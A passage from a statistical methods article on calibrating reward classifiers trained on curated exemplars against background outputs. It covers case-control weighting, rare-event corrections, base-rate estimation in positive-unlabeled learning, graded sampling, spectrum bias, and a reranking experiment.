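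The main drawback of weighting is that it reduces precision. Scott (2006), in *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*, mentions a rule of thumb that the largest weight should be at most ten times the smallest. In a meningitis study in Auckland, with about 250 sick children and 250 controls, the ratio was about 1,000. Weighting was about 50% efficient there, so it needed about twice as much data as the unweighted method for the same precision. In a study of brain cancer, it was less than 20% efficient. Scott's examples suggest that the loss can be severe when cases are very rare, although King and Zeng consider it small.

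Wang proves that shifting the intercept is at least as precise as weighting when the developer keeps every exemplar and samples the background. When the developer instead copies exemplars to balance the sets, weighting is at least as precise as shifting the intercept.

Weighting also invalidates the standard errors that ordinary software reports. In King and Zeng's simulations, these errors became more biased as the researchers dropped more zeros. White's robust formula came close to the true values.

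### When the model is wrong

The argument for weighting is that shifting the intercept cannot correct the weights on the features when the true log-odds are not a weighted sum of those features. In that case, the weights depend on the ratio of exemplars to background outputs, as in the oatmeal example, where a weight changed sign.

Fithian and Hastie showed that logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near one half, and balanced sampling changes which outputs have such probabilities. At a base rate of 2%, balancing raises an output's probability of being good from 1% to 33%, or from 50% to 98%. If a straight line cannot fit both outputs, it will therefore fit the 50% output more closely in the population and the 1% output more closely in the balanced sample.

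Scott gives an example with one feature, x, whose benefit diminishes. The true log-odds are a constant plus 4x − 0.6x², and one person in 400 is a case. The curve is slight enough that a standard test on 200 cases and 200 controls would detect it only about half the time. The slope of the true curve is 4 − 1.2x, and a straight-line fit finds the slope at one point on it. Which point depends on the weights:

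| Total weight of controls to cases | Where the fitted slope matches the curve | Fitted slope | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (no weighting, equal samples) | x = 1.16 | 2.61 | 100% |
| 10:1 (compromise) | x ≈ 1.46 | about 2.25 | 70% |
| 400:1 (population weights) | x = 1.76 | 1.89 | 16% |

One more unit of x therefore multiplies the odds by 13.6 in the unweighted fit and by 6.6 in the fully weighted one. With more data, the weighted fit converges to the line that a regression on the whole population would give. The unweighted fit converges to a line that depends on how many controls the researchers drew.

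Xie and Manski (1989), in *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples*, advise against the unweighted method unless the researcher really believes the logistic model. They argue that if the model is false, the unweighted result has no natural interpretation, while the weighted fit is still the best logistic predictor for the population. King and Zeng also prefer weighting when the researcher knows the base rate and doubts the model.

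Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, conclude that the greater robustness of weighting "is not always justified". In the example above, with 200 cases and 200 controls, the weighted slope is so imprecise that, on average, it lands farther from its own target of 1.89 than the unweighted slope does. The weighted slope also has a small-sample bias of 0.24, which the 10:1 compromise reduces to 0.04.

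Fithian and Hastie's simulations also show the drawbacks of weighting. With a wrong model and about 2,000 data points, weighting cut the squared bias from 0.15 to 0.023 but raised the variance from 0.043 to 0.16, so the total error hardly changed. With a correct model, weighting doubled the variance. However, *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples* (Lumley, 2017) shows that the more efficient method can lose its advantage even when the model's error is too small for any test to detect reliably. In the worst case, that method's bias is about as large as the extra variability from weighting.

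A developer with a few hundred exemplars and a simple model can fit it both ways, as Scott recommends. If the feature weights agree, the more precise fit is the better choice. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong, and adding a squared term or an interaction may fix it. If it doesn't, the choice depends on which outputs matter most. Population weights fit the slope among outputs with a higher chance of being good, and training moves a policy towards such outputs. That favours at least partial weighting for a reward, if there are enough exemplars to support it.

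### With few exemplars

Even a correct model gives biased results when one class has few cases. Williams (2018), in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, quotes the sociologist Paul Allison, who points out that the problem is the small number of cases, not their rarity. Twenty cases are too few in a sample of 1,000 or 100,000, while 2,000 cases in 100,000 are plenty.

King and Zeng correct for this bias in two steps. The first estimates the bias in every coefficient. For each training output, the analyst takes V, the variance of its fitted logit, and calculates V · (D − 0.5). A regression of these values on the features, in which each output has weight D(1 − D), gives the estimated biases, and the analyst subtracts them from the original coefficients. In a simple case where only the intercept is unknown, the bias is roughly

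(ȳ − 0.5) / [n · ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

where n is the size of the sample. With 20 exemplars and 980 background outputs, this is −0.024, so the odds come out about 2% too low. With equal sets it is zero. Models with more features have larger biases.

The second step allows for uncertainty. If P is the corrected probability and V is now the variance of its logit, the final estimate is

P + (0.5 − P) · P(1 − P) · V

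This raises probabilities below one half. If the logit behind the 0.155 in the first table had a standard error of 0.5, V would be 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 0.166. Subtracting the same amount would give a nearly unbiased estimate, but King and Zeng add it because adding gave a smaller average squared error in their simulations.

*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite of King and Zeng. In its simulations with ten features, the second step gave the worst results of ten methods in almost all settings and overestimated the average probability by up to 39%. King and Zeng's main simulations had only one feature, which may explain the disagreement.

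A popular alternative is Firth's method, which penalises the fit to remove most of the bias in the coefficients. For a two-by-two table, this amounts to adding half an observation to each cell. Puhr and colleagues give an example in which 5 of 100 people in one group and 1 of 5 in another have the disease. The ordinary estimates of risk are 5% and 20%, and Firth's are 5.4% and 25%. Both of Firth's estimates are higher because half of the added observations are cases, a larger share than in either group. Puhr and colleagues correct this by keeping Firth's slopes and refitting only the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the observed share of cases. This changes the estimates to 4.9% and 22.8%.

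*Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* notes that Firth's method pulls predicted probabilities towards one half, which is harmless when the two outcomes are about equally common. A developer with 30 exemplars and 30 background outputs can therefore use the method unmodified and then shift the intercept, but one with 30 exemplars and 3,000 background outputs needs to refit the intercept before shifting it.

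### When the shift fails for neural classifiers

The correction formulas assume that D(x) is right for the training mixture, so that among outputs with D(x) = 0.9, nine in ten really are exemplars. Neural networks often rank outputs well without meeting this condition. Suppose that all of a network's logits are half or twice their correct size. With a clean pool, equal sets and a base rate of 2%, the corrected probabilities are:

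| Size of the network's logits | Output that should score 0.9 | Output that should score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct size | 5.8% | 0.68% |
| Correct | 15.5% | 0.23% |
| Twice the correct size | 62% | 0.025% |

Logits that are too small in magnitude pull the corrected probabilities towards the base rate, and logits that are too large push them away from it. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, simulated both errors in data where about 2.1% of outcomes were positive. The shift was exact for a perfect classifier. The corrected probabilities were wrong by 0.75 percentage points on average when the classifier's probabilities were too close to one half, and by 2.4 points, more than the base rate, when the classifier's probabilities were too extreme.

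Penalties on the weights, such as weight decay, make logits too small in magnitude. The corrected probabilities are then too low for outputs that resemble the exemplars and too high for those that resemble the pool. Puhr and colleagues found that ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, strongly overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. If the penalty also covers the intercept, it pulls the average D(x) towards one half. All the corrected probabilities then tend to be too high when the pool is larger than the exemplar set, and too low when it is smaller.

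Early stopping usually has the same effect as a weight penalty. A network's logits typically start near zero and grow during training, so they are too small if training stops too soon and can be too large if it stops later. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that a network's calibration and its ability to separate the classes peak at different points in training. They recommend stopping when separation is best and correcting calibration afterwards.

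Perfect separation causes the largest errors. If some combination of features perfectly separates the exemplars from the pool, larger weights always reduce the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* points out that the numbers software reports then depend on when it stopped. D(x) approaches 1 for outputs like the exemplars and 0 for the rest, so shifting the intercept barely changes it. For example, lowering a logit of 20 by 3.9 still leaves a probability above 99.99%.

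This error is easier to notice with a mixed pool, because the score has a ceiling. In the example, the true value of exp(s) cannot exceed 50, so D(x) should never be above 0.98. If many scores are higher, the network has memorised its training data, t is too high, or the exemplars differ from the pool in something other than quality.

Overconfidence is a milder form of the same error. A model that fits accidents of its training sample produces logits that are too extreme for new outputs. Corrected probabilities are then too high for outputs like the exemplars and too low for the others. *To tune or not to tune* notes that even ordinary logistic regression gives weights that are too far from zero when data are few or sparse. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations with ten features and about 25 cases among 500 people, the true log-odds rose by only 0.80 on average for each unit of predicted log-odds.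 When the features had half as much effect, the rise was 0.43.

The intercept shift can also fail when some exemplars are artificial. SMOTE, a common method for balancing data, creates new positives by interpolating between existing ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that shifting the intercept after SMOTE left the AUC at 0.863, as it should, but did not improve calibration. Interpolation changes the features of the positives as well as their number. The same could happen if a developer uses a language model's paraphrases to enlarge a small exemplar set. The sign of the error would depend on how the paraphrases differ from the originals.

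A developer can check for these errors without grading any outputs. The density ratio averages 1 over the pool, because multiplying each output's frequency in the pool by its density ratio gives its frequency among the exemplars, and those frequencies add up to 1. The average of exp(s) over fresh background outputs should therefore be n1/n0. In the worked table with a clean pool, it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Halving the logits lowers it to 0.91, and doubling them raises it to 2. With doubled logits, the expected number of good outputs among the 100,000 would be about 3,600 instead of 2,000. This check can reveal logits of the wrong size, but correcting them takes graded outputs, which can show how much to scale the logits and how far to shift them.

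## Finding the base rate with a labelled sample

Every corrected probability depends on the base rate t, which the exemplars and the mixed pool do not determine, however large they are. The pool does put an upper limit on t, and several algorithms estimate t by assuming it equals that limit. Grading a random sample of outputs takes more work but doesn't need that assumption.

### Why two samples are not enough

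A mixed pool is a blend of good and bad outputs:

p(x) = t · p(x|good) + (1 − t) · p(x|bad)

We can estimate p(x|good) from the exemplars and p(x) from the pool, but we can't estimate p(x|bad) from either. Garg, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* why this leaves the base rate t undetermined. For any base rate smaller than the true one, we can count the surplus good outputs as bad, and the equation still holds with a different p(x|bad). More data of these two kinds can't rule out the smaller rate.

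In the worked table, 60% of good outputs and 20.8% of all outputs cite a source. All of these base rates fit those two figures exactly:

| Supposed base rate | Bad outputs that would cite a source | Chance that a source-citing output is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4% | 2.9% |
| 2% (the true rate) | 20.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 28.8% |
| 34.7% | 0% | 100% |

When reviewers pick exemplars from a single batch, t must be at least the share they picked, but the data allow a range of values above that. Elkan and Noto could estimate t in this scenario only because their proof assumes that every exemplar has features that guarantee it is good.

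### The ceiling on the density ratio

The last row of the table is the upper limit. The ceiling on mixed-pool scores also works in reverse: because the density ratio cannot exceed 1/t, t cannot exceed 1 divided by the largest ratio. In terms of the classifier's output, for every x,

t ≤ (n1/n0) · (1 − D)/D

Source-citing outputs have a ratio of 0.6/0.208 = 2.88, which caps t at 34.7%. A clean pool gives no cap.

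The cap is also a quick check on a classifier. Suppose that the two sets are the same size, the developer believes that t is 2%, and an output scores D = 0.99. Then exp(s) is 99, and the corrected probability is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, which is impossible. There are three possible causes:

- The base rate is too high. A true score of 0.99 allows a t of at most 1/99, or about 1.0%.
- The exemplars don't represent good outputs. To explain this score, curators would have to pick good outputs like this one at least 1.98 times as often as the average good output.
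- The classifier is overconfident. Among fresh outputs that score about 0.99, half of them drawn from each source before scoring, 99% should be exemplars. If a fifth of all exemplars score that high, only about one pool output in 500 should, so this test needs a pool of several thousand.

### Algorithms that estimate the base rate

Mixture-proportion estimators add an assumption that makes the cap equal to t, usually that some recognisable kind of output is always good. This is plausible for images of handwritten digits but harder to defend for essays, where a bad essay can look much like a good one. Other methods assume a shape for the log-odds, as Imbens and Lancaster did. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) loosens that assumption by replacing straight lines with a flexible curve for each feature.

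Elkan and Noto's method is the simplest. It estimates c, the share of good outputs that reviewers picked, by averaging D(x) over held-out exemplars. Dividing the share of the whole batch that reviewers picked by c then gives the base rate. On protein records, where positives and negatives hardly overlapped, every estimate of c was within 0.15% of the true value, 0.876.

Overlap makes the estimate of t too high. Suppose reviewers pick 40 of the 400 good answers in a batch of 1,000, and the only feature is whether an answer cites a source. D(x) is then 0.067 for answers that cite a source and 0.025 for the rest, and its average over the exemplars is 0.05. The estimated base rate is 0.04/0.05 = 80%, twice the true 40%. It would also give source-citing answers a 133% chance of being good. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) corrects this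 kind of overestimate with a penalty that rules out such impossible values. Here the penalty would lower the estimate to the cap of 60%, which is still too high.

Ivanov (2019), in *DEDPUL*, aims openly for the cap and accepts that the true t may be lower. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to separate exemplars from the pool, and score each output with a version that did not train on it.
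2. Estimate how common each score is among the exemplars and in the pool, and divide the first by the second to get a density ratio. Smooth the result.
3. Start with t = 1. Multiply each pool output's ratio by t to get a probability, and cut any value above 1 down to 1.
4. Average these probabilities over the pool. The average becomes the new t. Repeat until t stops changing.

The density ratio averages 1 over the pool, so the average in step 4 equals t unless step 3 has cut some values. Cutting lowers the average, so t falls until no value exceeds 1. In the worked table with a 2% base rate, t goes from 1 to 0.61, 0.45 and 0.39, and settles at 0.347. If errors in the estimated ratios make t fall to zero, the method tries a grid of values for t and looks for the point where cutting begins.

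Ivanov found that taking the most extreme ratio gave much worse estimates, because it relies on one noisy point. DEDPUL still works when the logits are the wrong size, because step 2 re-estimates the ratio from the scores.

Best bin estimation, by Garg and colleagues, avoids estimating densities:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and score the rest.
2. For each possible threshold, divide the share of pool outputs above it by the share of exemplars above it.
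3. Choose the threshold at which this ratio, plus a margin for sampling error, is smallest. The margin guards against thresholds that only a few outputs pass.
4. Report the ratio at that threshold as t.

If a share v of the pool outputs above the threshold are good, the ratio is t/v. The estimate is therefore right if all of them are good, and twice the true value if half are.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on data in which half of the unlabelled examples were positive. Their combined method alternates best bin estimation with retraining, and each time leaves out the pool examples that look most positive. The average errors, in percentage points, included:

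| Data | Elkan and Noto | DEDPUL | Best bin | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles, in two groups | 19.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Dogs against cats | 22.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training the first three methods, an advantage that a developer would not have. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the true share is 50%, but it is half the true value when the share is 2%. In *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, Kumar and Lambert (2023) found that when the true share was 1%, DEDPUL estimated at least 2% on every data set they tried.

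### What biased exemplars do to the estimates

Biased exemplars usually push these estimates down. In the headings example, good outputs with headings are half of all good outputs but 75% of the exemplars. Suppose t is 40% and a classifier can separate good from bad perfectly. Good outputs with headings are then 20% of the pool, so DEDPUL and best bin estimation would both give 20% divided by 75%, or 26.7%. Elkan and Noto's average would give 32%. Overlap between good and bad outputs pushes the estimates up, so the two errors can partly cancel without anyone noticing.

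Kumar and Lambert try to correct this by sorting the exemplars into clusters, estimating each cluster's share of the pool separately, and adding the results. With one cluster for headings and one for plain text, the example gives 20% + 20% = 40%, which is correct. In their tests with biased positives, only this method came close to the true value at every base rate. It still assumes that exemplars were selected evenly within each cluster, and it misses any kind of good output missing from the exemplars. The user must also know beforehand that selection was biased, because the clustering step always finds at least two clusters.

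Doctors often leave visible findings out of their X-ray reports, so a missing mention doesn't prove that a finding is absent. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, correct a preference loss for the estimated share of such omissions. When they deleted 30% of the mentions of enlarged hearts at random and supplied the true base rate, the corrected model detected 78% of cases and an uncorrected one 68%. On real reports, they used best bin estimation as one source of the base rate. There the correction didn't help recover omitted cases of enlarged heart, and a statistical test showed that the omitted cases differed from the reported ones. It worked better for two other findings, which passed the test. They also found that the base rate controls a trade-off between missed findings and false ones, and that a slightly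 low value is safer than a high one.

### Grading a random sample

The direct way to find the base rate is to have people grade a random sample of the outputs that the reward will score. The graders should apply the same standard as the curators, without seeing the scores. The base rate holds for one policy and one set of prompts, so the developer has to draw and grade a new sample as training changes the policy.

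Suppose graders find 8 good outputs in 400. The estimate is 2%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. The more familiar formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when good outputs are rare. If graders found no good outputs among 400, that formula would put t at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would run from zero to 0.95%.

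With a mixed pool the same size as the exemplar set, an output with D = 0.9 has a probability of 9t, so this interval allows anything from 0.09 to 0.35. Narrowing it takes many more labels:

| Outputs graded | Good ones found | 95% interval for t | Probability at D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1.5% to 2.7% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 0.16 to 0.21 |

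The graded sample also helps explain an impossible score. An output with D = 0.99 would require t to be at most 1.0%, which is at the bottom of the interval from 400 labels. Biased exemplars or an overconfident classifier are therefore more likely causes than a wrong base rate.

Graders distort the estimate more by passing bad outputs than by failing good ones. If they wrongly pass 1% of the 392 bad outputs in the sample, or about four, the estimate rises from 2% to 3%. If they instead fail a tenth of the good ones, it falls only from 2% to 1.8%. Having someone regrade the dozen or so outputs that passed is therefore worthwhile.

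### Refitting the slope and intercept

The same labels can correct logits of the wrong size. With a clean pool, the developer fits a logistic regression in which the classifier's logit is the only feature:

corrected logit = a + k · s(x)

Elkan and Noto mention this method, Platt scaling, as one of the two most common ways to calibrate a classifier. If the classifier is already right, k is 1 and a is the usual intercept correction, which is −3.89 for equal sets and a base rate of 2%. If the network's logits are twice their correct size, k is 0.5. With a mixed pool, s(x) isn't linear in the log-odds, so the developer should first convert it to a probability and use the logit of that probability. This fails if any probability reaches 1. The developer can then still use isotonic regression, the other common method, because it fits steps that never go down and assumes no particular curve.

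Eight good outputs are too few to estimate k well. In the worked table, 400 labels would give a 95% interval for k from about 0.2 to 1.8, so the logits could still be twice the correct size. It is safer to leave k at 1 and refit only a, so that the predicted number of good outputs matches the number found.

Neither method removes a preference for headings, because both treat all outputs with the same score alike. With a larger graded sample, the developer could remove it by adding headings to the regression as a second feature. In the headings example with a clean pool, the weight on headings would be about −1.10, which would cancel the bias.

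### Spending labels where they tell most

Most of the 400 labels go to outputs that are obviously bad. Two-phase sampling uses cheap information about everything to decide where to collect expensive information. Here the classifier scores all 100,000 outputs, the developer divides them into bands by score, and graders label a random sample from each band. Suppose that the bands look like this:

| Score band | Outputs | Share good | Good outputs | Labels |
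|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 4% | 720 | 150 |
| Bottom | 80,000 | 0.35% | 280 | 150 |

To estimate t, the developer multiplies the share of good outputs found in each band by that band's share of all outputs, then adds the three results. The standard error is about 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 810 labels to match that precision. Graders also find about 57 good outputs, instead of the 8 expected in a simple random sample of 400, which helps far more in estimating the slope.

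The bottom band needs labels because it holds 14% of the good outputs and causes about 60% of the remaining variance. The 150 outputs labelled from it will usually include no good ones, and a single good one adds half a percentage point to the estimated base rate. Even if the sample has none, up to 2.5% of the band could be good, so the developer should report that uncertainty too.

The design comes from medicine. White introduced it in 1982 and suggested taking equal numbers from each cell of a table of disease by exposure, so that small cells would be represented in the sample (Lee, Scott and Wild, *On the Breslow-Holubkov estimator*). The design can have more than two phases. *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, also by Lee, Scott and Wild, describes a prostate cancer study that first asked men about affected relatives, then collected detailed family histories from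 some of them, and finally took blood or tissue from the families with three or more cases. A developer could likewise have a language model grade a sample of the scored outputs, then have specialists regrade part of that sample.

In White's design, researchers already know who is ill when they choose the second sample, and may pick cases and controls at different rates. To correct for this, the analyst adds a constant to the logit in each group, or stratum:

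ln[(cases chosen / cases available) / (controls chosen / controls available)]

When a developer samples by score alone, good and bad outputs in the same band are equally likely to be chosen, so this constant is ln 1 = 0. The developer can therefore fit a and k to the graded outputs without weights, as long as the straight-line model is right. The developer still needs the weights to estimate the base rate. In the example, 14% of the graded outputs are good, which is seven times the true rate.

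Kobayashi and colleagues checked their training data with a stratified sample. A radiologist judged 62 of 70 preferred reports (88.6%) to be clinically correct, including only 14 of the 20 where the original report had mentioned the finding and 28 of the 30 where it did not indicate whether the finding was present. That last group made up 64% of the training data but 43% of the sample, so the 88.6% does not estimate accuracy across the whole training set.

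### Reporting a range

A developer who knows only a plausible range for t can still report useful results. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, recommend stating the lowest and highest plausible values of t and calculating each result across that range. They prefer this to using a single best guess or a probability distribution that the researcher can't justify. More data would normally correct a bad guess, but more case-control data don't, because they contain no information about t.

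Probabilities and risk ratios move in one direction as t rises, so the two ends of the range are enough. The difference between two probabilities rises and then falls. Its maximum is (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1), where OR is the odds ratio, so the analyst must check whether the peak lies inside the range. For the clean-pool odds ratio of 6 in the worked table, the peak is at a base rate of 45%, and the results are:

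| Result | Nothing known about t | t between 1.0% and 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good, with a source | 0% to 100% | 3.0% to 10.8% |
| Chance of being good, without one | 0% to 100% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Ratio of the two | 1 to 6 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Difference between the two | 0 to 42 points | 2.5 to 8.9 points |

Even a rough range for t settles the ratio almost completely, but leaves the chances themselves uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

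These ranges ignore sampling error in the odds ratio. To include it, King and Zeng draw about 1,000 sets of plausible model weights, recalculate both ends of the range for each set, and report the outer limits. They applied this to a study of bacterial pneumonia in people with HIV, which had 350 cases and 700 controls. Earlier research put the share who catch it between 9.7% and 29%. The original article reported an odds ratio for smoking between 1.81 and 3.64. King and Zeng also estimated that smoking raised the probability of pneumonia by 5 to 27 percentage points, and that a smoker's probability was between 13% and 47%.

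King and Zeng advise researchers to justify the limits on t in the methods section and then report the quantity that readers care about instead of the odds ratio. If the limits are in doubt, researchers should use the widest ones or show how the results change. In this example, a developer would write that an output scoring 0.9 against the mixed pool has a 9% to 35% chance of being good, based on 400 graded outputs. King and Zeng warn that their method does not correct for selection bias, so this range is too narrow if the curators favoured some outputs over others.

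## Testing the classifier before it is used

Knowing the exact base rate doesn't fix a classifier that ranks outputs badly, so the developer has to test the ranking too. Developers usually set aside some exemplars and background outputs before training, then check how well the classifier tells them apart. This shows whether the classifier has memorised its training data, but it is a poor guide to how well the classifier will sort the policy's own outputs, because any bias in how the developer collected the training set is also in the test set.

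### The base rate in the test set

Suppose a classifier passes 90% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of bad ones (its specificity). In a test set of 500 good and 500 bad outputs, it passes 450 good ones and 50 bad ones, so 90% of the outputs it passes are good. This share is its precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value. In the worked example, where 2% of 100,000 outputs are good, the classifier passes 1,800 of the 2,000 good ones and 9,800 of the 98,000 bad ones. Only 1,800 of the 11,600 outputs it passes are good, a precision of 15.5%.

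If only 2% of outputs are good, the classifier would have to reject 99.8% of bad outputs for 90% of the outputs it passes to be good. A test on 500 bad outputs could hardly confirm this, since a single error changes the measured specificity by 0.2 percentage points. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a classifier that rejected everything would be right 98% of the time.

The AUC avoids these problems by comparing one good output with one bad output at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. To compute it, the developer needs outputs known to be bad, but a mixed pool also contains good ones.

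### Good outputs in the background

With a mixed pool, the developer compares a random exemplar with a random output from the pool. With probability 1 − t, the pool output is bad, and the exemplar scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability t, the pool output is good. If the exemplars are typical good outputs, the exemplar then scores higher half the time. Adding the two cases gives

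observed AUC = (1 − t) · AUC + t/2

With a mixed pool, a perfect classifier therefore has a measured AUC of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80 at a base rate of 40%, and 0.99 at a base rate of 2%. If citing a source is the only feature, as in the worked table, the AUC is 0.70 with a clean pool and 0.62 with a mixed pool at a base rate of 40%.

A developer who knows t can reverse the formula and recover the true AUC as (observed AUC − t/2)/(1 − t). Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, extend this to exemplar sets that contain mistakes. If a share d of the exemplars are bad, then

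observed AUC = (1 − t − d) · AUC + (t + d)/2

With 10% bad exemplars and a base rate of 40%, a perfect classifier has a measured AUC of only 0.75. Jain and colleagues also show how to find the precision at any cut-off without labelling bad outputs. If every exemplar is good, the precision is the base rate t times the share of exemplars that pass, divided by the share of the pool that passes. They found their corrections effective on twelve data sets, in which up to a quarter of the examples labelled positive were actually negative.

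A mixed pool makes a classifier look worse than it is. But the corrected AUC can be too high, because the formula assumes the exemplars are typical good outputs, and curators often pick the most obvious ones.

### Spectrum bias

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this problem spectrum bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients in case-control studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease, so testing these patients raises the test's measured sensitivity. The choice of controls also raises its measured specificity, because very healthy people rarely have other conditions that look like the disease.

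For a reward, suppose that the classifier passes 95% of obvious successes but only 70% of subtle ones. It also rejects 95% of obvious failures, but only 70% of answers that are polished and wrong. If 80% of the exemplars are obvious successes and 80% of the test pool are obvious failures, the measured sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If only half of the policy's good outputs and half of its bad ones are obvious, both figures are really 82.5%. The difference looks small, but it nearly halves the precision when good outputs are rare:

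| Base rate | Precision expected from the curated test | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 34% |
| 40% | 86% | 76% |
| 80% | 97% | 95% |

Two large reviews measured this kind of inflation in medicine. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the ratio is 9/(1/9) = 81. When both are 82.5%, it is about 22, so the curated test in the example inflates the ratio about 3.6 times.

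In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues compared 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies found through published meta-analyses. Studies that recruited patients and a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise with 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses and looked at who the cases and controls were. The diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls as in studies of a clinical cohort, but only 1.1 times as high in other case-control studies. This suggests that choosing extreme cases and controls inflates the ratio more than sampling by outcome does. The evidence is thin, however, because only five studies,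 covering two tests, compared such extremes, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval for the other 37 case-control studies, from 0.4 to 3.4, is also too wide to rule out a threefold effect.

There is a good theoretical reason to blame the choice of people. Sensitivity depends only on the sick and specificity only on the healthy, so changing the ratio of cases to controls affects neither. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested this by drawing cases and controls 100 times from one group of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. On average, the samples gave nearly the same accuracy as the full group, and using more controls made the estimates more precise. Because the researchers knew the size of the full group,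 they could also estimate each patient's probability of disease.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe the riskier designs as having two "gates" into the study, one for sick people and one for healthy people. They consider such designs useful early on. If a test can't tell severe cases from healthy people, there is little point in trying it on harder cases. By the same reasoning, a low AUC on held-out exemplars is a good reason to reject a reward classifier if the pool is clean, but a high AUC isn't enough to accept it.

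The inflation doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that leaving out four studies whose control groups were people not suspected of having the disease barely changed the overall results. The remaining five studies gave a specificity of 99%, so healthy controls could hardly have raised it. Their sensitivity was 80%, with an interval from 59% to 92%, so some inflation of sensitivity is still possible.

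Researchers still use the riskier design. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* rated 8 of 17 accuracy studies at high risk of bias in patient selection, almost always because they compared people who had established cancer with healthy volunteers. One study took its controls from hospital staff at routine health checks.

A test group can also be too narrow. Rutjes and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was half as large (0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9) in studies of patients already referred for the test as in studies that enrolled everyone with certain symptoms. They suspect that doctors treat the most obvious cases without the test and never refer the least likely ones, so mostly difficult cases remain. The range is similarly narrow when a reward classifier is used to choose among one policy's answers to a single prompt.

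### A high AUC and a small gain

The PARED experiment of Wiliński and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of performance can differ. Its reward is based on eight features: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, the shares of five topics, and the length in tokens. The logistic regression also uses their squares and 28 pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and an intercept.

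The researchers fitted one classifier for adult readers and one for children, each on 1,600 exemplars from GPT-5.1 and answers from GPT-OSS-20B. They tested both on prompts not used in training, then used them to choose among GPT-OSS-20B's answers. For each of 400 new prompts per audience, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 answers, using eight versions of the prompt and varying amounts of randomness. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answer the classifier scored highest with a random one of the other 15. It made each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

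| Audience | Held-out AUC | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.833 | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% (48.8 to 59.3) |
| Children | 0.910 | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% (57.2 to 67.8) |
| Both | | 383 | 275 | 142 | 58.2% (54.4 to 61.9) |

The interval for adults includes 50%, the win rate expected from random choice. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the overall rate to 56.8%.

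Wiliński and colleagues say the gain was small because the 16 answers were similar and because telling two models apart is different from ranking one model's answers. In one of their control experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the exemplars and the other with neutral instructions. The AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original task with both audiences pooled, so much of the original separation may have come from differences between the two models. However, GPT-5.1's neutral answers may also have been better than GPT-OSS-20B's, which would make them harder to separate from the exemplars even for a classifier that judged only quality.

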